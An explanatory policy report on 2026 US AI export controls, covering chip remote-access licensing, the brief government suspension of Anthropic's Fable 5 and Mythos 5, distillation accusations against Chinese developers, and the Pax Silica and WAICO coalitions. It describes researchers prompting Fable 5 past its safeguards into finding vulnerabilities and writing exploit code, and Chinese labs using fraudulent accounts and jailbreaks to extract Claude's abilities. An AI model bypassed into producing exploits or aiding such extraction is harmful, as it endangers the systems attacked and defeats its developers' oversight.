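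Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes two ways in which the requirement is broader than the phrase "remote access" suggests. It covers a data centre whose customer trains models for Chinese companies or supplies models to them, even if no Chinese company ever logs in. It also covers foreign-made servers that contain any relevant American item, however small its share of the value. The requirement has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show a user, because BIS thinks they pose less of a threat. The exception matters to companies such as ByteDance, whose business depends on these systems.

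Private companies have to do most of the checking. BIS treats a supplier as knowing something if the supplier is aware that it is highly probable, so a server maker in Taiwan can't protect itself by not asking questions. It has to find out whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners, keep records, and warn the buyer that a later change of use may need a licence. Katten advises that if the data centre won't provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

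The rule also affects companies that design chips but own no data centres. Since 2025, factories have had to presume that certain advanced processors are AI chips that need a licence, unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list or the factory can show otherwise. This requirement was a response to orders like the one through which Huawei apparently obtained processors from TSMC. The November rule leaves factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Holland & Knight warns that designers in Israel, a close American ally with a large chip industry, cannot qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

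### One data centre under two rules

Suppose a Malaysian company with no foreign owners runs a data centre in Johor, near Singapore. It wants 5,000 H100 chips, with a combined score of 79 million. A Chinese internet company will rent 2,000 of them (about 32 million points) to train a chatbot, and local customers will use the rest.

Under the Diffusion Rule as BIS wrote it, the company would have needed a licence or a standing authorisation, because its order was about three times the yearly amount it could import without one. A licence would have used up a tenth of Malaysia's default allocation. The Chinese tenant would have mattered less, because renting chips out was still not an export in itself, though officials could have asked about the tenant before approving the sale.

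BIS never enforced that rule, so in practice the Malaysian company could buy all 5,000 chips without a licence until November 2026 and rent out as many as it liked, as long as it knew of no military purpose.

Under the November 2026 rule, the Malaysian company needs a licence to import the chips, whoever its tenants are, because it is located in Malaysia. It needs a second licence to serve the Chinese tenant, whose 2,000 chips are more than two and a half times the limit. If the tenant was there before 19 November, the company must have the second licence by 17 February or end the service. It could instead cut the tenant to 700 chips, about 11 million points, and serve it without that licence.

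| | Diffusion Rule as written | Practice, May 2025 to November 2026 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian owner imports 5,000 H100s | Licence or standing authorisation; a tenth of Malaysia's allocation | No licence | Licence |
| Chinese company rents 2,000 of them | Not an export in itself | Not an export in itself | Licence |
| Chinese company rents 700 of them | Not an export in itself | Not an export in itself | No licence |
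| American owner imports 5,000 H100s | Licence or standing authorisation | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports |

Small changes to the example can alter the outcome. If the tenant rents 400 chips in Johor and another 400 at a linked site in Thailand, the total is 800 and the operator needs a licence. Routing the contract through a reseller in Singapore does not change this. If the Chinese company uses all 2,000 chips to recommend products in an online shop, the licence requirement for the tenant no longer applies. If the data centre's owner is American, it can import the chips freely, but BIS's summary lists no similar exemption from the limit on Chinese tenants.

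The limit of 750 chips hinders the training of large models but does not prevent it. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same performance score as the H100. With 750 it would have needed more than five months, if nothing else changed. Renting 700 chips from each of several operators would not help much with a single training run, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly and would then probably count as linked. Chinese companies are likely to keep renting chips abroad to run finished models for customers, since that work is easier to divide among unconnected sites. The control applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it does not appear to cover chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States.

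### Costs for the named countries

The Diffusion Rule limited the quantity of chips that Poland and India, as well as Malaysia, could import, so Washington did not have to know who used them. The November rule leaves most countries free to import, which avoids the offence that the Diffusion Rule gave to most of the EU, but it depends much more on identifying the customer through ownership records. A data centre may belong to pension funds, private equity firms and cloud companies at once, and CNA's experts expect this to make it hard to tell who is responsible for what happens inside.

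For the countries it does name, the November rule is in some ways harsher than the Diffusion Rule, which had a licence-free allowance of 1,700 chips a year. A university in Bangkok now needs a licence for even a modest cluster, unless it rents from an American cloud company. Hendrichs expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links and says that lenders won't release money without a delivery date for the chips. Some Malaysian data-centre deals were already on hold before the rule came out. He expects the losers to include telecoms companies, research institutes and governments that want to own their computing power. He notes that AI adoption can continue through American providers, but that the ambition "to be the place where the computing sits" suffers.

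BIS treats the five countries alike although they differ in how well they police exports. Singapore and Malaysia have export control laws, Thailand has not fully put its own into effect, and Indonesia has no dedicated law, according to Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore. BIS listed Malaysia even though it had begun requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025 and its trade minister had said, days before the November rule, that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Governments have less reason to pass good laws if doing so does not earn an exemption, although Wihardja thinks the rule could still be a "wake-up call" that leads to stricter regulation and makes the region more attractive to investors.

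BIS may not have the power to do this. It previously supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to regulate remote access. WilmerHale points out that the November rule seems to go beyond chip exports and regulate a service that foreign companies provide outside the United States. BIS calls the requirement a "logical extension" of existing controls and attaches it to the chips, which remain under American jurisdiction after export. A court may accept that argument for chips sold after November 2026, because the buyer knew the conditions. The argument is weaker for a Malaysian company that bought its chips in 2024, when BIS's published position was that renting them out was not an export.

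A foreign operator may not find it worthwhile to test the question, because Washington can punish it without going to court. BIS can refuse it future chips or put it on the Entity List. The Commerce Department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. These threats work only while American chips are hard to replace. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but it has trouble making enough chips for China. An operator in Malaysia that turned to Huawei would also have to consider BIS's 2025 warning that using its chips might be illegal.

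## Access to American models and barriers to Chinese ones

A company that cannot buy or rent advanced American chips can still pay to use an AI model that runs on them. The leading American developers keep the weights (trained parameters) of their strongest models on servers they or their partners control, and customers send in prompts and receive answers. Until June 2026 the developers largely decided for themselves which foreigners to serve, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already refused customers in China. That month the US government intervened and cut off people Anthropic had been willing to serve, many of them in allied countries.

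### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, particularly against hacking. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. The company had earlier given access to Mythos to organisations, including power and water suppliers, in more than 15 countries, as Rose, Rinke and Payne report in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

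On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg (2026), it required the company to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered transfers to a hospital in Germany, an Indian engineer working in Boston, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

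Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the controls were necessary. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

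Anthropic then gave weaker models the same tasks. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order denied Britain and Japan an ability that China already had. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result. The government could also reasonably have worried about what abilities a better bypass would unlock, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model.

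Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that the law did not require a review for this type of letter.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation against exports that might help military intelligence services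 in listed countries, including China and Russia.

Lutnick required a licence for every foreigner, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The second ground, concern about Chinese military intelligence, is a poor fit for so broad an order. It might justify refusing customers in China, or customers who might pass the model on.

A more basic difficulty is that using Fable 5 may not count as an export. Export law controls the "release" of technology to a foreigner, including inside the United States, where lawyers call it a deemed export. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS's older advice on renting out computing power supports the same conclusion. The essay calls it "a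 considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and a reply as a release.

Commerce's best answer is probably distillation. If a competitor can train its own model on millions of Claude's answers, access does give away some of the technology. The essay finds this unpersuasive because the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the version of ordinary software that a computer runs, even though engineers can painstakingly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is fair, though reconstructing one program gives a competitor much less than imitating a model that can write programs.

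On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The June letter has a weaker legal basis than the November 2026 rule on remote access because the letter applied to a service rather than to chips.

### How access came back

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, exempting Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees and letting Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. The partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

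On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | Selected partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Listed American organisations |
| From 1 July | General public, worldwide | American organisations; Anthropic still discussing wider access with the government |

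In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks. It also promised officials earlier access to models that matter for national security, prompt reports of serious bypasses of its safeguards, and computing power for government research. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

Under these terms, Washington kept informal influence after the formal control ended. Mythos 5 no longer needed an export licence, but on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on when its foreign partners could regain access. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June. Under that process, developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and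 agree with officials on which partners get it first. A foreign hospital or water company has no obvious way to apply for early access.

### The G7 at Évian

G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked to Lutnick about letting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the most advanced American models despite the restrictions. European officials argued this would help them defend their computer systems against rivals such as China. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said such access was in the "mutual interest" of both sides, according to The National (2026). Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, wanted the technology to be available to all countries, but added Europe had to catch up.

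About a dozen technology executives joined the leaders for lunch on 17 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, citing CNBC's unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Amodei wanted members to cooperate on "structured access" to leading models (access on agreed conditions) and on trade in chips and components that excludes China. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead such a group.

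OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and analyze risks impartially. The forum he described could include China, whereas Amodei's plan for chips excludes it. All three men run companies that would gain from assured access to allied markets, and Amodei was negotiating with Washington to get his company's products back on sale.

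The lunch produced nothing binding. President Macron said afterwards that a number of democracies would build a platform for common standards on frontier models, to keep them from "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes", and that ministers would meet in September to complete the work (Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). In the one paragraph on frontier AI in their joint statement on growth, the G7 leaders only asked finance ministers to discuss risks and a group of cyber experts to share information. The statement did not mention access for trusted partners.

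The G7 still engaged with China on some issues. On 11 June, the day before the Anthropic order, its members held a video conference on global economic imbalances, and China took part.

The sequence of events gives little support for the idea that the Europeans' appeal helped to restore access, though it may have. The first trusted partners were American, and Lutnick gave Anthropic's progress on safeguards as his reason for relaxing the controls. A State Department representative defended the episode by saying that American dominance in technology and protecting critical technologies are "not mutually exclusive", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who runs Pax Silica, said that carefully managing the release of advanced models protected partners from attack. This is a reasonable argument for keeping Mythos 5 from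 hackers, but a less convincing one for keeping it from the partners' own defenders.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation is a legal technique in which a developer sends a strong model many prompts, records the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute concerns developers who distill a competitor's model without permission.

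In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. The same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 per account, about what a busy programmer might produce, which helps explain how the accounts could blend in.

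Kratsios took up the accusation for the White House on 23 April in a memo to federal agencies. He said that actors based mostly in China were using proxy accounts to avoid detection and were extracting proprietary information with jailbreaks, which are tricks to bypass safeguards (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). He promised to share information with American developers and help them coordinate their defences. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would require the government to publish a list of those responsible and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

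Anthropic can see who opened accounts on its service and what they asked, so it is well placed to detect such campaigns, but it also competes with the companies it accuses. Its total measures how much text the accounts exchanged with Claude, not how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports Kratsios's concession that distilled models do not match the full capabilities of the originals. Distillation may therefore explain part of why Chinese models trail American ones by so little, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

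DeepSeek had already answered a similar accusation that OpenAI made in early 2025. In a paper on its R1 model, published in Nature that September, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models. It accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained text generated by those models, a problem most developers face because they train on the open web. The American position is also somewhat awkward, because American developers trained their own models on large amounts of other people's writing, often without permission.

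The campaigns also show how hard it is to exclude users by nationality. Anthropic already barred users in China, but it says the three companies got in with false accounts. In June it could not quickly tell which customers were foreign, so Americans lost access to Fable 5 too. Keeping Chinese developers away from American models without cutting off allies would require AI companies to check identities much more strictly, and honest customers would bear most of the inconvenience.

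### Blocking models that anyone can download

Chinese developers, by contrast, have mostly published their models' weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, costs much less to use than the leading closed models. American businesses, especially small and medium-sized ones, have adopted Chinese open-weight models because of their low price. According to Business Standard, American policymakers have discussed restricting such models on national security grounds since Kimi K3 came out.

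Several governments already restrict Chinese AI, but mainly when it is offered as a service. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems within days, and South Korea suspended new downloads of its app from February to April. Texas banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices.

Privacy was a large part of the reason for banning the DeepSeek app, which sends what users type to servers in China. A company that downloads the model's weights and runs them on its own computers sends DeepSeek nothing. It may still worry about things like political censorship built into the model's answers or hidden flaws in the code it writes, but a ban on the app does not address those.

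Published model weights are hard to exclude because anyone can copy them to another site, adapt them and rename the result. Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3, and the US government can't order it to. A source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that Congress could instead make it illegal to download or deploy Chinese models. Such a ban would probably work on banks, government contractors and large cloud companies, which have lawyers and auditors. It would do little about a start-up that had adapted a Chinese model and forgotten, or chosen not to disclose, its origin.

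The law might also hinder a ban on Chinese models. An executive order on foreign threats to American information technology was designed for imports, so it would suit such a ban better than it suited the Anthropic order. But the statute that authorizes the executive order bars the president from restricting "informational materials". The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers it arguable that this protection covers Fable 5, and the case for protecting a Chinese model's published weights could be at least as strong.

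Nvidia has signed open letters against restricting open-weight models. This is consistent with its interests, since a business that runs a freely downloaded Chinese model in the United States still has to pay for chips. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up roughly 670 gigabytes when stored as 8-bit numbers. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least five just to load the model. American chip rules can therefore limit who runs large Chinese models abroad, but they can't stop people from downloading them.

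Beijing could also restrict access to Chinese models through export licensing. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation technology to its list of exports that need a licence, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm. Adding AI models to the list could stop Chinese companies from publishing new ones, but people who had already downloaded Kimi K3 would keep it. Foreign users would miss later improvements, and Chinese developers would lose much of their appeal abroad.

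### Whether cutting off allies helps China

The concern in Europe was partly about reliability. A bank that builds its security checks around Fable 5 can lose them suddenly because of a letter from Washington to another company. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a Chinese model that the bank has downloaded. Customers may accept more risk for better American models, but the June order made that risk much easier to imagine.

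China made its rival offer during the same week. On 17 June its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a planned AI cooperation organisation, and Zhao Haibing, a senior economic official, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development". The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) concluded that developing countries had "a clear choice" between free Chinese models and American ones that they could not afford or might lose access to. This overstates the contrast, because Anthropic's older models remained available throughout and other American companies kept selling theirs.

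There is little evidence so far that the suspension itself drove allies to Chinese models. European leaders responded by asking Washington for more access. France, Canada and Japan all had AI companies of their own at the Évian lunch, and the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto read the guest list as a sign that the G7 members other than the United States wanted technological sovereignty. For these governments, a domestic model is the more likely alternative to an American one, even if it is weaker.

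The popularity of Chinese models among small American businesses is also poor evidence for the effect, because price is enough to explain it. Price also explains why some African researchers have chosen DeepSeek. Good evidence would be a customer who could afford American models but switched to a Chinese one after June 2026, citing the risk of losing access. The eighteen-day suspension was probably too short to cause many such switches, because replacing a model means testing the new one and rewriting the software around it. A longer or second suspension would be a much better test.

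## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The State Department had been running an American-led AI coalition, Pax Silica, for six months when Dario Amodei proposed such a coalition to the G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026. Pax Silica mostly concerns chips, minerals, energy and data centres, and governments join it by signing a short declaration. On the day Amodei spoke, China was inviting countries to join its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based on a treaty. By August, Pax Silica had 25 signatories and WAICO had 38, and the State Department had drafted a letter warning its partners that they could not belong to both.

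### What the Pax Silica signatories promised

Under Secretary Jacob Helberg convened the first Pax Silica summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Published accounts differ on who signed the founding declaration. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) and Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the page for an event at which Helberg spoke, list seven countries: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* and Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* add the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. Both countries attended the summit, so the longer lists probably include attendees that did not sign.

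If the shorter list is right, the Netherlands, home of ASML, had not signed when the coalition on chip supply chains began. Taiwan, home of TSMC, attended only as a guest.

The declaration, which NE Global reprints in full, is mostly a statement of intentions, in which the signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek" but promise very little. They want closer economic ties and cooperation between their companies in areas ranging from mineral refining and energy to software and advanced AI models.

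They come closest to a promise in saying that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from chips to finished applications. They also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices in countries outside the group, and to cooperate on investment security, which usually means screening foreign purchases of sensitive companies.

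The text does not name China. It refers to "countries or entities of concern", and American law uses a similar phrase for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The signatories seek to build and use only telecoms systems, cables and data centres that are free from the control of such countries. Few governments could do this quickly if they took it literally, because Chinese companies have supplied networks all over the world. But the signatories only "seek" to do it, so they can take as long as they like.

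The declaration creates no secretariat, budget or court. It has no procedure for expelling signatories and does not stop them from joining other organisations. A minister can sign it without asking parliament, which helps explain how quickly the group grew.

In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the promise of access a "volte-face" from the AI Diffusion Rule and noted that Washington had not yet attached any licensing requirements to the offer.

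### Twenty-five members and a statement on regulation

Helberg held a second summit in Washington on 25 June 2026 and announced nine new parties, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The regulatory news service MLex gives ten for the same week in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The difference may be due to whether each count includes the European Union, which is not a country, or a party that signed a few days earlier. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

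The EU's signature is a little surprising, because the Diffusion Rule had restricted most of its members 18 months earlier. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents signing as good for European business and for the EU's "tech sovereignty", its aim of depending less on foreign suppliers. The Commission had just adopted measures that included a second Chips Act to strengthen Europe's own semiconductor supply, so it was joining an American coalition while trying to depend less on American technology. The declaration allows this because its signatories say they want to reduce dependence without specifying on whom.

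At the same summit, 35 countries signed the separate AI Opportunity Statement. Signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* reports that Japan's foreign ministry lists the statement's subjects as AI innovation, research, computing infrastructure, energy and critical minerals.

MLex summarises the Statement as a commitment to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations" on AI. This is the closest Pax Silica has come to making rules for AI. The Statement takes the opposite approach to the G7's code of conduct and follows the position that American delegates had taken at the United Nations.

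In February, only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the UN's scientific panel. Four months later, nearly three dozen governments signed an American text on regulation. A government can want both light regulation at home and a UN panel that studies the risks, so the signatures do not show that these governments had changed their minds. Jewish Insider reports that the June summit also brought together investors and executives. Governments seeking data centres therefore had good reason to sign, regardless of the text's content.

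### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten Pax Silica governments signed a further text in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. They were the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The EU did not sign, nor did Kazakhstan, which had joined in June. Their absence may mean little, since Helberg called the meeting a "Founders Retreat" and may not have invited them.

Most of the declaration defines two terms. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy and communications networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

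Governments need definitions like these before they can align their export licences or their screening of foreign investment, but the definitions are still far from usable as controls. An exporter cannot calculate whether a chip confers "undue economic leverage" in the way it can calculate whether the chip reaches the American performance score of 4,800. The signatories would have to agree on lists and limits, and on who decides doubtful cases.

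The second definition could cause trouble among the members. In 2021 a Chinese state-owned company opened a container terminal at Haifa in Israel, one of the signatories. The declaration does not settle whether such a terminal is under "hostile control" or merely has a foreign operator.

The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and Tulsa Today lists five proposed ones:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
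- the adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs"
- security and resilience

In law, "safe harbor" usually means an exemption for companies that meet set conditions, but it could also mean a physical harbour here, because much of the text is about ports. A legal exemption would be much more valuable to Singapore, because the Commerce Department filed its new licence requirement the next day.

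The signatories did not agree on a name for the technology either. They explained in a footnote that "super intelligence", Washington's new term, refers to "artificial intelligence" for some of them.

### WAICO's founding agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

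*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is supposed to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, ensuring that different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI.

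The agreement covers AI "exclusively for civilian purposes", according to the Kazakh news report *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* (Zakon.kz). Like the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue, WAICO therefore leaves out military uses, which Washington gives as its main reason for restricting chips.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, nine days after the UN's own Dialogue in Geneva had ended. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023, and said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). His support was useful to Beijing, but it didn't make WAICO a UN agency, and the United Nations has no control over it.

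The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Asian founders included Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. No G7 or EU member signed, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August, 38 countries had signed.

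### Whether WAICO legally exists yet

In July Xi spoke of WAICO as an established organisation, but by then governments had only signed its agreement. Signing a treaty of this kind usually shows that a government means to join. The state becomes bound later, when it ratifies or accepts the treaty, and the treaty normally takes effect once enough states have done so.

China ratified the agreement in early November. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, took the decision, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, a newsletter post (Mchunu, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify, according to *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, a report in the Italian newspaper La Verità. WAICO therefore had dozens of founding members for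 nearly four months before any of them ratified its founding treaty.

Russia was next, or among the next, to accept the agreement. The Russian state media outlet Вести.ru reported on 18 November, in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting it. The Russian foreign ministry then had to notify the Chinese government, which keeps the treaty's official documents.

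It is less clear when the agreement takes effect. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November 2026. But it gives the same date for the Russian decree and probably conflates the two. China had ratified only a few weeks earlier, and treaties with dozens of signatories seldom take effect that soon after the first ratification.

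WAICO began work before these formalities were complete. By August it had set up a secretariat in Shanghai, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. However, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a note from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, said that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

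Members then met in Beijing for what the Tehran Times calls the organisation's first summit (*Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). Iran's delegates proposed an AI ethics department, and an Iranian official said some other members liked the idea. Members had probably not finished deciding on WAICO's structure, since they were still proposing departments.

The Iranian delegation also showed how hard it may be to keep discussions to civilian subjects. Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, a foreign ministry official, accused the United States and Israel, neither of which had a delegate there, of using AI in a war against Iran. He said that an attack on a school in Minab had killed 168 pupils, and he asked the members to treat military AI as a serious danger.

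The Chinese ministry's account of the founding agreement does not mention voting rules, members' contributions, or any power to bind or penalise members. China provides the headquarters, and Guo said in November that it would take charge of getting the organisation running. China will therefore probably pay much of the early cost and have the most influence over who works there.

### "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing"

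In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft said that participation in Pax Silica was incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It urged governments to "choose deliberately" and warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It also described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides*.

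The draft named neither China nor WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways", according to Business Today's *Can't have both*. In the official's view, a government could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a Chinese initiative that promoted a competing vision of AI.

The letter would have changed the terms on which governments had joined Pax Silica, since the declaration they signed does not require them to stay out of other organisations. A government that wanted to remain in both Pax Silica and WAICO could also have disputed the State Department's proposed test. WAICO's published aims are so general that it is hard to find an expectation in them that conflicts with Pax Silica, and so far it asks very little of its members.

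At least ten of the 35 countries that received the threat were not members of Pax Silica, so the State Department could not have expelled them. For these governments, the letter would have been a warning about the conditions for joining later, and perhaps about their relations with Washington in general.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups, and its dual membership caused concern in Washington. But expelling it would have hurt Pax Silica, because Kazakhstan has large reserves of the minerals that chip makers need, and the group exists partly to find suppliers of such minerals outside China. Because the two groups overlapped so little, the letter makes more sense as an attempt to stop other partners from following Kazakhstan.

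The State Department probably never sent the letter. The copy Reuters saw was undated, and the official said internal discussions were continuing. The department declined to comment on the leak. The letter was still unsent when The Next Web wrote about the draft, a month after WAICO's founding, and there appears to be no public report that it was sent later. The leak may have made sending it unnecessary, because all 35 governments could read the message in the press. The leak also gave the department a chance to see how those governments would react to an ultimatum before issuing one.

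China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that such actions would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told Global Times that Washington was "drawing a digital curtain" to split the world market in two.

The draft was convenient for Beijing, which could now point to an American document in which the US told governments to choose sides. In July, China had published a position paper on cyber governance and taken it to a UN meeting in New York. Much as its ambassador had in Geneva, China argued that all countries have the right to choose their own path in digital technology.

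China has no rule of its own against belonging to both groups. When China ratified the agreement in November, Guo said it hoped more countries would join WAICO. In principle that includes the United States, which makes Beijing's position easier to defend in public than Washington's. China gives up little by being open, though, because Washington is very unlikely to join an organisation that is based in Shanghai and relies on the Chinese government to get it running.

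### What membership is worth

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Political declaration, December 2025 | Treaty, July 2026 |
| Members | 7 at the launch, 25 by August 2026 | 29 at the signing, 38 by August 2026 |
| How a country joins | It signs | It signs, then ratifies or accepts |
| Organiser | US State Department | Chinese government, with a secretariat in Shanghai |
| Subject | Supply chains for AI, from minerals to models | Civilian AI, technical standards, open source |
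| Position on belonging to both | Draft letter against it, apparently unsent | No published objection |

Pax Silica mainly offers its members introductions and investment. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα διεκδικούν συμμάχους στην κούρσα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek account of the Reuters story, describes it as a non-binding initiative that gives members access to joint investment opportunities in AI projects. Such access could be worth a lot to a country with minerals to sell or land and electricity for data centres.

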